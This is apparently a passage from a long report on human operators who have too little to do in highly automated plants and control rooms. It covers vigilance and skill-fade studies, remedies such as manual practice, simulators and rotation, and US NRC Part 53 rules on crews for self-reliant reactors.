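Situation awareness means knowing the plant's state, what it implies and where the plant is heading. An operator who runs a process by hand picks up much of this from the work, because each adjustment shows how the process responds, but one who supervises automatic controls has to look for it. The controls can also mask faults. In the formaldehyde plant, a controller could compensate for a leak in the methanol tank by opening the nitrogen valve further and further. The pressure would look normal until the valve was fully open, and only someone who had been watching the valve would know why the pressure then fell.

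*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reports a four-hour experiment, much closer to the length of a shift. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) describes it in more detail. Thirty people each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. Software planned the vehicles' movements and prompted them to decide on a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. Participants sat three to a room, with magazines, snacks, their phones and the internet, while cameras recorded what they paid attention to.

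The compulsory work took 1.87 per cent of the time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. But people did six times as much as they had to, mostly by making extra plans and starting extra searches, which brought their utilisation to 11.4 per cent, or 27 minutes. Utilisation was about the same in all three groups. People spent 44 per cent of the session not looking at the task, 22 per cent looking at it while doing something else, and 34 per cent fully attending to it. Full attention fell from hour to hour and levelled off in the third hour, much later than the vigilance decrement usually does.

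The loss of attention had surprisingly little effect on results. People who attended more tended to do better at finding and destroying targets, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and just missed statistical significance. Cummings and colleagues report that reaction times to the system's prompts generally decreased over the four hours. Taken literally, that means people responded faster even as their attention fell, possibly because of practice. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. The second-best, who scored 1 per cent below the top scorer, switched periodically between the task and other things.

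Hart measured situation awareness by sending participants questions about the mission in a chat window. Those who interacted more with the system tended to answer less accurately (a correlation of −0.50). They had invented the extra work for themselves, and it also interfered with the automation. For each additional percentage point of utilisation, the share of time the vehicles tracked their targets fell by about 0.6 of a point, because people kept interrupting plans that were working. A bored plant operator who adjusts set points for something to do could cause trouble in the same way.

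The experiment can't show how much a quiet period harms performance, because it had no busy group for comparison. The three groups were meant to have different workloads, but the extra work participants chose evened them out. Hart therefore compared the results with an earlier study that used the same simulation at moderate workload. Some of the underused participants did better than people in that study, and some did worse. The experiment also didn't end with an emergency. It does show that people in a quiet job look for work and stop paying continuous attention, and that many of them still perform adequately when the task requires only a small action every so often.

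### Forgetting how to do it

Skills fade at different rates. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

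Airline pilots fly all the time, but automation does much of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether flying this way has the same effect as not flying. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator and removed the automation piece by piece. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) turned off, but the pilots' handling was mostly sound. On the approach to the airport area, they flew 48 assigned courses without either aid and strayed from only one.

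Navigation was much worse. Casner and colleagues turned off the computer that follows the route and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. They could work the equipment, since 15 of the 16 tuned in the beacon and reached it, but then they lost their place in the procedure. Seven missed the point at which a pilot who can't land should begin to climb away, six flew the wrong heading after it, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a serious navigation error.

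The instrument failures are the part of the experiment most like an abnormal condition in a plant. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that warns of such failures, then made three instruments give misleading readings.

| What the pilots did (out of 16) | Lagging altimeter | Wrong heading indicator | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarked that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
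| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Identified the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Strayed from altitude or heading, or approached a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed something odd even without the warning system, so alarms would have helped little with noticing. They had more trouble working out what to do next. All five pilots who didn't compare the lagging altimeter with the others drifted more than 300 feet from their altitude. When the airspeed reading was false and no cockpit instrument gave a reliable speed, half the pilots set off the stall warning between four and thirteen times before they sorted the problem out.

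Casner and colleagues think that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them if they let their minds wander. The researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, 20 per cent of the answers had nothing to do with the flight, compared with about 7 per cent when the pilots flew without aids. Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. With only 16 pilots, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.83, so the link could be very weak or very strong. It may also have a different cause, since pilots who are worse at concentrating might both daydream more and navigate worse, even if their skills hadn't faded. Nobody had tested these pilots at the start of their careers, so the experiment can show which skills were weak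 but not how much they had declined.

*A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) is less reassuring about manual flying. In the study, 57 Airbus pilots with contrasting amounts of practice and training flew a 45-minute approach and landing without the flight director, and practice and training had a significant effect. These results are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues if manual flying skills become rusty without disappearing, which is how Casner and colleagues describe what they saw.

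In a plant, this means an operator who hasn't worked a valve by hand for a year will probably still do it reasonably well, but is more likely to have trouble working out why the pressure is falling or remembering which step comes next. Operators described a similar loss to Bullemer's team when they said that advanced control made it hard to remember how to run the process themselves. In the earlier example, each crew went five years on average between emergencies, fifteen times as long as Mengelkoch's pilots went without flying.

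Simulator training should shorten the gap, but only if it covers unfamiliar failures. Seven of Casner's pilots said they practised with puzzling instrument readings at least sometimes in their airline's refresher courses, and they did no better with the three faults than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suspect that the courses repeat the same few familiar failures. An operator can rehearse a reactor trip every year and still be no better than anyone else at handling a fault that the simulator training never included.

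### Does having little to do shrink attention?

Psychologists disagree about why people perform badly when they have little to do. In *Human Performance in the Spotlight*, Young describes mental workload as a balance between a task's demands and the resources a person has to meet them, such as attention, skill and experience. On the traditional view, a person's capacity for attention is roughly fixed and performance suffers when demand exceeds it, so an idle operator should have plenty of attention to spare.

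In 2002, Young and Stanton proposed the malleable attentional resources theory, which holds that an operator's attentional capacity shrinks when demand stays low. As an invented example, suppose a fully engaged operator has a capacity of 100, routine work demands 10 and an emergency demands 70. If capacity were fixed, the operator could handle the emergency. But if it has shrunk to 50 during a quiet night, the emergency is too much until capacity recovers.

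Young and Stanton's main evidence came from a driving simulator in which they varied how much of the driving was automated. Drivers also compared pairs of rotated figures whenever they had attention to spare. Young and Stanton divided the number of correct answers by the time drivers spent looking at the figures, and this ratio fell as the automation did more. They took this as a sign that drivers had less attention available. But drivers with nothing else to do may have taken longer over the figures because they had no reason to hurry.

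Hart uses the theory to explain why participants with more compulsory work responded more slowly to prompts, though even they had very little to do. This looks like weak support, because if shrunken capacity slows people down, those with the least work should have been slowest. The busier participants may also have responded more slowly because some were in the middle of one task when the prompt for another arrived.

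Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews take nearly the opposite view in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). They argue that watching for rare signals looks easy but takes continuous effort, so people get worse because they tire. Several older laboratory results fit this well, and would be surprising if the problem were too little demand. Detection is worse, and declines more, when harmless background events arrive every 2 seconds than when they arrive every 12, even if signals are just as likely among them. It is also worse when events come at irregular times and watchers can't rest in between.

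Extra tasks should help people monitor if capacity shrinks through lack of demand, but hurt if monitoring is exhausting, as the effort theory holds. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's result favours the effort theory, because people monitored well when they had nothing else to do and badly when they also had to fly. Adams's finding that people watched many-source displays for hours with hardly any decline favours giving operators more to do. Loeb and his coworkers found that greater mental demand helped only up to a rather low level, beyond which the decline returned.

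Daydreaming is a simpler explanation. The operator's capacity stays the same, but some of it goes to unrelated thoughts, as Casner's figures suggest. This would also explain why attention seems to return quickly. According to the National Academies report, Wickens and colleagues found that people doing two tasks at once can shift their attention within a few seconds when one suddenly becomes harder. If shrunken capacity recovered that fast too, it would hardly matter in an emergency that lasts 15 minutes. Until someone measures how long recovery takes, no one can say what Young and Stanton's theory means for a plant.

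The answer may also depend on the control room. Watching a display full of meaningless changes is similar to the laboratory task with frequent background events, and the effort would tire operators. Filtering out those changes could leave them bored instead.

### When the quiet suddenly ends

A crew sized for the worst case has to go from very little work to as much as it can handle, perhaps within a minute. The National Academies' *Workload Transition*, edited by Huey and Wickens, examines such jumps. It concentrates on tank crews, who may wait for days before a battle, and also considers nuclear stations, airliners, ships and emergency medical teams. According to the National Academies, the workload experts its panel consulted agreed that the move from underload to overload was an important problem in many jobs and that researchers had given it little if any attention.

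The National Academies' *Recommendations for Research* concludes that many anecdotes and case histories suggest performance after such a jump is sometimes seriously or dangerously poor. Systematic evidence was sparse, and case histories give a biased picture because investigators study failures and rarely write up a crew that went from idle to overloaded and coped.

The panel does describe how a sudden jump could go wrong. People under stress may concentrate on one part of the problem and miss another that has become more urgent, as the panel suggests may have happened in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station. When they have too many tasks, they don't always put them in the best order. Teams can fail even if each member performs well. In medicine, where specialists train separately, the National Academies report finds growing evidence that coordination can break down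 and conflicts arise when routine suddenly turns into an emergency. A plant crew whose field operators spend the night outside the control room might have a similar difficulty, though its members at least train for the same emergency.

A quiet period gives operators time to prepare. The National Academies panel points out that people who know what is likely to come can finish some tasks early and make contingency plans, which reduces the peak workload. The hour before an emergency could therefore help or harm the crew's response, depending on how they used it. Preparation works best for predictable peaks, such as a planned start-up, and less well for sudden events such as a lightning strike.

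A slow start after a quiet night would raise the number of operators a plant needs, just as time spent on diagnosis does. If the crew of four in the earlier example lost the first three of its 15 minutes, the plant would need five operators, since 45 ÷ (12 × 0.8) is 4.7, and their normal utilisation would fall from 7.5 to 6 per cent. If the delay came from having too little to do, adding the fifth operator would worsen its cause by leaving everyone with even less to do. The three-minute delay is invented, and the effect depends heavily on its length, so it would be worth measuring how long real crews take to start responding.

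### Are the experiments a fair test of trained crews?

Many of these findings come from volunteers who watched an artificial display for a small payment. A plant operator has colleagues, alarms, years of training and a good reason to care. An engineer could reasonably doubt that an operator responsible for a reactor would lose interest in the same way as a student watching a clock pointer.

Training and motivation don't seem to be enough to prevent the problem. The radar observers who prompted Mackworth's research had both, and lives depended on what they saw. Casner's pilots were experienced professionals in a realistic simulator. They knew they were being tested, which would normally make people more careful, but they still lost their place in the procedure.

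Alarms are a stronger objection, because they take over much of the monitoring that laboratory volunteers do badly. An operator who has drifted off will usually hear one. Alarms therefore reduce much of the worry about the vigilance decrement, but much less of the worry about skill fade, because an alarm doesn't tell the operator how to find the cause. They also don't help if the designers didn't fit one for the fault, or if the operator has learned to ignore them.

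Quiet periods in control rooms also tend to come at night, so it is hard to tell the effects of idleness from those of tiredness. The National Academies panel considers lack of sleep especially harmful to people doing undemanding monitoring. In Jensen's study, nuclear operators on real shifts rated themselves more alert when they were busier. Late in the night, each extra point of workload went with about 0.37 of a point more alertness. This fits the belief that work keeps people awake, but drowsy people may also put off work that can wait. Nobody tested whether the more alert operators would have handled a fault any better.

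However realistic the simulator, an experiment can show how a long quiet period affects operators only if it includes a long wait. Amazu and colleagues tested 92 people on the formaldehyde plant in 2025. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. In the tank scenarios, the fault began 60 seconds after the start, so participants had no time to get bored and the results can't show how boredom affects an operator's response.

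A fair test would give trained crews the same fault after ten minutes and after six quiet hours, with the alarms working, and time how long they took to notice, diagnose and correct it. It would have to run both by day and by night to separate the effects of idleness from those of tiredness. It should also include a fault that sets off no alarm and one the crews had never practised, because the existing evidence gives most reason to expect trouble in those cases.

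## Why is underuse called a design problem, and what can job design change?

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who automate a plant leave its operators responsible for dealing with trouble but remove the regular work that kept them able to do it. If operators become inattentive or out of practice during quiet periods, telling them to try harder will therefore probably fail.

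### How the design creates the problem

Designers often regard operators as unreliable, so they automate every task they can specify well enough for a machine and leave the rest to the operators. In the formaldehyde plant, a controller holds the tank pressure, while operators have to deal with faults in the cooling water. Bainbridge calls the leftover tasks an arbitrary collection and says designers may have given little thought to helping operators do them.

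The operator now has to watch the automation and, when it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires practice. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while beginners make it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so after years of watching, a formerly experienced operator may be a beginner again. Such an operator has to wait after each adjustment to see its effect, and can't easily tell whether the fault or a clumsy correction caused a swing. People usually take over when something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

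They also need to understand the process. Bainbridge argues that operators build this understanding by controlling a plant and seeing the results, and recall it more easily the more they use it. She worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time, and in the earlier staffing example the whole emergency lasts 15 minutes.

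Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge took Mackworth's research to mean that nobody can keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that alarms have to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Operators also cannot check the automation's decisions as it makes them, because it works faster and takes more into account than they can, so they can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

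The design creates a job that only someone already controlling the plant could do well. It gives operators a duty but removes the practice they need to perform it, and they can't make up for that by trying harder when they are needed. This would be true even with a single operator, but staffing for the worst case makes it worse because more people have to share the little practice available.

Casner's 747 pilots kept most of their hand-flying skill but had trouble with diagnosis and procedures, so Bainbridge may have worried too much about touch and timing. The Canadian nuclear operators monitored actively during normal running, which suggests that "impossible" is too strong a word for watching a plant. Her conclusion still holds, because an operator in an emergency needs diagnostic skill at least as much as manual skill, and normal running gives little practice in diagnosis.

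### Why trying harder isn't enough

One traditional way to make operators pay attention is to have them keep a log of readings. Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A log is therefore evidence that somebody was at the console, but not that they understood the readings.

Supervision has a similar limit. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. The managers' presence did nothing to keep the operators in practice. Punishing an operator who misses a fault doesn't help much either if the replacement has the same quiet console and is just as out of practice.

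Effort makes some difference. The pilots in Casner's study made fewer navigation errors if their minds wandered less, and an operator who keeps thinking about what the plant will do next will probably respond better than one who doesn't. But concentration can't give operators experience of a fault that has never happened.

Strauch's 2017 article *Ironies of Automation*, which borrows Bainbridge's title, applies her argument to later accidents. In one, a Boeing 747 lost power in one of its four engines while cruising. The autopilot held the course by steering harder and harder against the uneven thrust, until it reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft went into a spiral dive, from which the pilots recovered only just in time. Investigators blamed the captain for not monitoring his instruments properly. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can hide a fault in this way, and recommended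 that the automation monitor for unusual corrections, a remedy that doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

Strauch's other cases include an oil pipeline that burst in Michigan in 2010. Operators in a distant control room misread the alarms for more than 17 hours and ran the pumps twice, which made the spill worse. They called in supervisors, who agreed with the wrong diagnosis. Calling in someone more senior does not help if that person is also out of practice.

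Strauch chose accidents that fit the argument and didn't count the occasions when operators took over successfully, so his cases show how such failures happen but not how often. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?*, found the same problems in three fields that rely heavily on technology, even though it had become faster and more reliable. They acknowledge that published cases can't show how widespread the problems are.

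### Hollnagel and Dekker's criticism

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) use Bainbridge's idea to criticise human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. They argue that the field treats variability in human performance as a fault to be removed through its usual remedies of training, procedures, design and automation. In their view, plants and aircraft work only because people vary what they do to fill the gaps designers left.

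Their best example comes from operating theatres, where anaesthetic teams received a new system for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. Its standard displays didn't let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so before each operation the staff went through a long series of steps to rearrange the display. They came to call the result the "normal" screen. The Canadian operators who "finished the design" of their control rooms did much the same.

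Hollnagel and Dekker also say that designers have invented an ideal worker who is "compliant for the most part but creative when necessary". A plant's managers want something close to this from an underused crew, who should follow procedures on most nights and improvise on the worst one. Bainbridge had already remarked that it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence, and Hollnagel and Dekker extend her argument without answering it.

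Researchers disagree about how much design can achieve. Bainbridge hoped that more ingenious technology would solve many of the problems. Hollnagel and Dekker think every design rests on an incomplete picture of the work, so a redesigned job will also have gaps that the operators must fill. They suggest asking workers what gets in their way and what is the stupidest thing the company asks them to do.

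Giving operators more freedom is sensible advice, but Hollnagel and Dekker don't measure whether it makes a plant safer. One of their own cases also shows the value of training. Nobody had told Boeing 737 MAX pilots about software that could push the plane's nose down, and they needed to know about it before they could adapt.

Bainbridge's central claim still holds despite the criticism, which arguably strengthens it, because people can't adapt well to a process they no longer understand. But the criticism weakens the hope that a designer could write the perfect job description for a quiet control room. It also gives managers a reason to try any job change on a few shifts and ask the operators about it before making it permanent.

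### Time at the controls

The most direct remedy is to let operators control part of the plant by hand for a short time each shift, as Bainbridge suggested. This exercises their timing, reminds them how the process responds and makes them learn its current state. The operators who switched their plant to manual at night may have been giving themselves this practice without permission.

The drawback of manual control is that people usually control a process less well than the automation does. If each of four operators takes a control loop for 15 minutes per shift, the loop runs by hand for one hour in eight. That might do almost no harm on a slow tank with a protective system, but on the formaldehyde reactor a temperature error would waste methanol and might trip the plant. Bainbridge expected some plants to find the idea laughable, and said that those plants must provide simulator practice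 instead.

When operators regularly take manual control, managers can also see who is still able to do it. Strauch describes the captain of a small airliner that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994. The captain had passed two qualifying examinations only on the second attempt, and in the month before the accident he typically let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. The autopilot didn't control the speed, and on the last approach he let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled. Strauch concludes that automation can hide weak performance as well as cause it.

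A plant could also leave operators a permanent share of the task. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested this in simulated air traffic control, where an automatic aid sometimes failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft. People who had worked with a lower degree of automation resolved the missed conflicts faster than those who had worked with a higher degree. This supports keeping operators involved, although a plant that keeps more work manual loses some of the benefit of automation.

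Neither arrangement gives operators much practice with faults. An operator who holds a steady pressure for 15 minutes learns how the valve normally behaves. This should help them recognise abnormal behaviour, but it won't teach them to trace a cooling-water failure.

### Handing a task back at intervals

Adaptive automation can change, during operation, which tasks it does and which the person does. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether briefly returning a task to people would make them better at monitoring it afterwards. Volunteers did the same simulated flying task as in the complacency experiments for three half-hour sessions, and again had to catch the engine malfunctions that an automatic routine missed.

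In the middle of the second session, some volunteers took over monitoring the engines for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Others got the task back only if they had been catching too few malfunctions. A comparison group had the task automated throughout. Both ways of returning the task improved monitoring once the automation was back on.

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of US Navy research, includes an earlier account of an experiment with the same design and 18 volunteers. Before the change, the volunteers caught about 35 per cent of the malfunctions that the automation missed. Afterwards, those who had taken the task back caught about 62 per cent. The comparison group still caught only roughly 30 per cent in the first ten minutes after the others handed the task over. Experienced pilots also improved, from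 a higher starting rate.

This is a large gain for ten minutes' work, but it wore off, and the volunteers still missed more than a third of the malfunctions. In a follow-up, people got the task back twice, with 20 minutes of automation in between, and their detection stayed above its earlier level. Over an eight-hour shift, that schedule would mean 16 manual spells, or two hours and 40 minutes in all. A longer interval might work nearly as well, but the experiment didn't test one.

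More frequent switching could be harmful. In another experiment in the Navy collection, people shared a tracking task with the automation, and control switched between them three to ten times in 20 minutes. Preliminary results suggested that performance got worse as the number of switches rose, but less so when people chose when to switch. Johnson, in *Teaming with Technology*, reaches a compatible conclusion from a meta-analysis of studies published between 2000 and 2025. Adaptive automation moderately improved performance and safety, but switching that was badly timed or hard to understand could reduce trust and make it harder for people to keep their skills. Johnson also found that adaptive automation reliably lowers workload. An underused crew needs more work, so a plant would have to set up the automation to return tasks to the crew during quiet periods.

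Applying the result to a plant raises a bigger problem. The simulated engines kept malfunctioning during the ten manual minutes, so the volunteers saw what the faults looked like and how often they came. A plant operator who takes manual control of a loop for ten minutes will almost certainly see no fault. If the benefit came from seeing faults rather than from having control, it may not carry over. Returning the task only to people who monitor badly would also be hard in a plant, because the automation fails too rarely to measure how well anyone monitors.

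### Practising rare events

Operators can use simulators to practise handling faults they don't encounter in a well-run plant. Bainbridge says the equipment needed depends on the skill being taught. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and pictures of a control panel are enough for learning some faults that show up in steady readings. Operators need a simulator that changes over time to learn about faults that develop gradually, and a highly realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions.

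No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Engineers also may not know how the plant would behave during a foreseeable fault that has never happened. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general strategies, partly with rare faults that the instructor knows about and the operators don't. Casner's results also suggest that to improve diagnosis, a plant should vary the faults in its drills more rather than repeat the same drill more often.

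Regular training increases the number of operators a plant needs. The nuclear operators Jensen studied spent five of every 30 working days in training. If the earlier example's figure of 20 operators for a four-operator plant left no time for training, the plant would need 24 to match that share, because each would be available for only five-sixths of their working days. The plant would then have six crews instead of five, and each crew would face a real emergency every six years on average instead of every five. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

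Part of this cost could be smaller than it looks for an underused crew, because a simple simulator in or next to the control room would let operators practise during quiet hours that the plant already pays for. But someone else has to watch the real plant while an operator is absorbed in a simulated emergency.

### False signals

A plant could also try to keep operators alert by adding fictional signals to the real ones, as airports already do. Real bombs and guns are so rare in hand luggage that X-ray screeners could work for years without seeing one. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that American aviation officials were introducing software that inserts fictional threats into the images throughout a screener's duty period. The officials hoped that the software would make screeners more diligent, and it would also record their responses.

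The method, called threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener spots the weapon, the system displays a message that the threat was fictional. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries now require the method. At many airports, screeners who catch too few of the false threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

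Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar idea with 102 students, who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only one display in ten contained a T, and students often miss targets that rare. For half of the students, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays in with 250 ordinary ones. Every extra display contained a T, and the students were shown where it was after they answered. As a result, these students missed fewer of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without raising more false alarms. The extra displays raised the overall share containing a T to one in four, and a later experiment suggested that this higher frequency mattered more than the feedback.

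However, when students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved mainly on whichever letter the extra displays showed more often. False signals of a sticking valve might therefore help operators notice sticking valves sooner but do little to help them notice other faults. Simulator courses that repeat familiar failures have the same weakness.

Fake signals also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of 600 projected images from a European airport. The screeners found something wrong with 34 per cent, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object or lay where no terrorist would put it. They found fault with 65 per cent of the images of loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of the images of bags. Screeners who learn to spot such mistakes could score well on the fake threats without getting better at finding real ones.

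Bainbridge had considered artificial signals in 1983 and thought it a mistake to make the automation fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which computer help made performance worse because people still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In the complacency experiments, people missed many failures even when the automation was consistently poor, so regular staged failures might destroy trust without making anyone check more carefully.

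Airport screening avoids much of this difficulty because the false threat isn't a failure of the X-ray machine, and the screener only has to report it. A plant operator who sees a falling pressure may open a valve within seconds. Doing so in response to a false reading causes a real disturbance, and mistaking a real reading for a test could be far worse. It would be safer to replay an old fault on a separate, clearly labelled screen and ask the operator to name it, but that is effectively a short simulator exercise.

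### Rotation

Changing places during a shift gives each operator a break from the screen. In laboratory results, detection declines mostly in the first half-hour of a watch, which suggests changing at least every half-hour. But Bainbridge's manual operators took 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for their process, so an operator who changed consoles every half-hour would spend half the time or more catching up. Changing every two hours would reduce that share to between an eighth and a quarter, but would do little to prevent the decline in detection.

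Rotation makes more sense as a way of broadening skills. In the earlier example, a plant with separate console and field operators had to keep seven people on shift, but five would be enough if each could do both jobs. With the same normal workload, their utilisation would rise from about 4 per cent to about 6 per cent. The improvement is small, but unlike most of these remedies, rotation reduces the number of underused people. However, each operator has to maintain two sets of skills and has less time to practise each.

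### Filling idle time without distracting the crew

The simplest way to deal with idle operators is to give them other work. Jensen's ratings suggest that this might keep them more alert. It is better for a plant to choose the work than to leave operators to invent their own, as the volunteers supervising unmanned vehicles did.

Giving operators extra tasks conflicts with a well-established rule that they shouldn't have distractions. HSE's *Report 348/2001*, a method for assessing crews, says plants should minimise distractions so that operators don't miss alarms. The complacency experiments support the rule, because other tasks made people worse at catching the automation's failures. Filling a night shift with paperwork could help operators stay awake but make them worse at monitoring.

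Some of the conflict disappears if operators can drop the added work at once. They can immediately stop reviewing procedures or studying an old upset, and both tasks refresh knowledge they may need in an emergency. They can't immediately leave a delicate repair they are supervising, because somebody has to make it safe first. They also can't drop duties that grow during an emergency, such as the firefighting that some American nuclear plants had assigned to operators before 1991.

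Even a short delay matters when the crew has little slack. In the four-operator example, the crew needs just over 14 of the 15 available minutes to deal with the emergency, so it can lose only about 56 seconds. If operators take longer than that to put down their work and return to their posts, the plant needs a fifth operator. A plant that adds duties should therefore time how long people take to drop them on a real night shift, rather than in a drill they expect.

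A larger crew can take turns watching the screen, with one person on watch and free of other duties while the rest do something useful nearby. A plant with one console operator at night can't do this, so any added work has to be something the operator can do in front of the screen and stop at any moment.

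## Can emergencies be handled without a standing crew?

Instead of giving an on-site crew more practice or better work, an owner could try to do without one. The case for a standing crew assumes that some emergencies need people and that those people must already be at the plant. The first assumption fails if the plant becomes safe on its own or its software can handle abnormal conditions. The second fails if a remote crew can look after many sites, at least for work that can be done from a console.

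### When is stopping enough?

A driverless train in trouble can stop and wait for help, but a chemical plant can't shut down every time something goes wrong. Bullemer's team found abnormal situations almost daily in most large plants. A plant that shut down for only one of them a week and took two days to restart would lose two-sevenths of its production and face the dangers of a shutdown and a start-up every week. Someone or something therefore has to deal with most abnormal conditions before the protective system shuts the plant down.

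Many designers of new nuclear reactors want natural forces such as gravity and convection to cool the fuel after a shutdown, without pumps that can fail or people who have to start them. If that works, a reactor could be left alone once it has shut down, much as a train can be once it has stopped.

### A reactor that needs no rescue

American rules now have a category for such reactors in Part 53, which the NRC (2026) describes as its first new set of rules for initial reactor licensing since 1989. Part 53 came into force on 29 April 2026, according to the NRC's *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10* (2026).

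Part 53 calls a plant a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" if the NRC agrees that it meets five criteria, which are listed in *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations). The safety analysis has to show that the plant meets its safety limits without counting on anyone to control an accident. The risk assessment and the analysis that divides safety functions between people and equipment have to show the same. Human action also can't be an important part of the plant's defence in depth, the extra layers of protection in case one fails.

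The remaining criterion is that no credible human error, whether a wrong action or a failure to act, can disable the safety features, and no credible equipment failure can require anyone to operate them by hand. This matters because underused operators may interfere as well as fail to act. In Hart's experiment, people with little to do interrupted automatic plans that were working. A plant that meets this criterion should stay safe even if a bored operator does something similar.

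These plants have "generally licensed" operators. The NRC approves each plant's training and examination programmes instead of licensing operators individually, as it does at other plants. Each plant sends the NRC a list of its operators every year. According to CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, a copy of the relevant rule, the operators must still be able to evaluate emergency conditions, shut the reactor down, send out maintenance staff and notify the authorities.

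eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* also requires a self-reliant plant to have enough of these operators to monitor its fuelled reactors continually, with somebody responsible at all times. They must be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are, and that section doesn't require them to be at the plant. But the staffing plan also has to cover fire brigades, security, maintenance and radiological protection, so a plant may still have people on site every night even if its reactor doesn't need them in an emergency.

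The rule could therefore shrink the crew without giving the remaining operators much to do. Suppose the plant in the earlier four-operator example met all five criteria. With no emergency work to staff for, one operator could do the normal work, and utilisation would rise from 7.5 to 30 per cent. That operator would still be idle most of the time and would get no practice at rescuing the plant. Part 53 also allows some of the routine work to be automated. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* permits a reactor to adjust its output to demand automatically, as long as an operator or an automatic system can refuse an unsafe request. An operator with no other duties must still be present to supervise when workers load or move fuel in the core, unless the reactor can refuel while running.

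Underuse would matter much less at such a plant, because an operator who reacts slowly can't make an accident worse than the analysis allows. But safety then depends on the analysis being complete. If the designers have overlooked a way for the cooling to fail, the operator will face an unforeseen emergency with even less preparation than operators have now. The NRC seems to have allowed for this. It requires every Part 53 plant, including the self-reliant ones, to have an engineer available to the operators under all conditions, in case they face a situation their procedures and training don't cover.

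The rule took effect in April 2026, so no plant has had time to build an operating record under it. The category shows what a regulator would accept as a reason for not relying on people, but it will take years to find out whether the performance of plants built this way matches their analyses.

### Plants that still rely on people

If a Part 53 plant doesn't meet all five criteria, the applicant has to propose and justify the number, positions and qualifications of its operators, and show that the crew is big enough. The older American rules set a fixed minimum based on large reactors cooled by ordinary water, which could be too many or too few people for a different design.

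The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) describes how the regulator reviews such a proposal. Reviewers begin with how the owner intends to run the plant, which conditions the crew will have to manage and what has gone wrong at similar plants. They then look at which tasks belong to people and which to automation, what each task requires and whether anyone's duties conflict. For example, a supervisor who has to oversee the whole plant may lose track of it while also working the controls. Finally, reviewers check how the proposed crew performed in tests.

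The plan can include people who aren't on site. The applicant has to state how long these people would take to travel from home, or to log in to the control system from home or another office, and the reviewers decide whether that is fast enough. The test described earlier for recalled staff therefore also covers remote login.

The NRC's rules allow the engineer to be off site if they can see much the same data as the crew and answer a request for help promptly. The NRC has previously accepted a response time of ten minutes. That is probably plenty for a slow reactor, but in the earlier example, where the crew had 15 minutes to finish everything, the engineer might join with only five minutes left. The engineer can advise the crew, but may not direct it or operate the controls without also holding an operating role.

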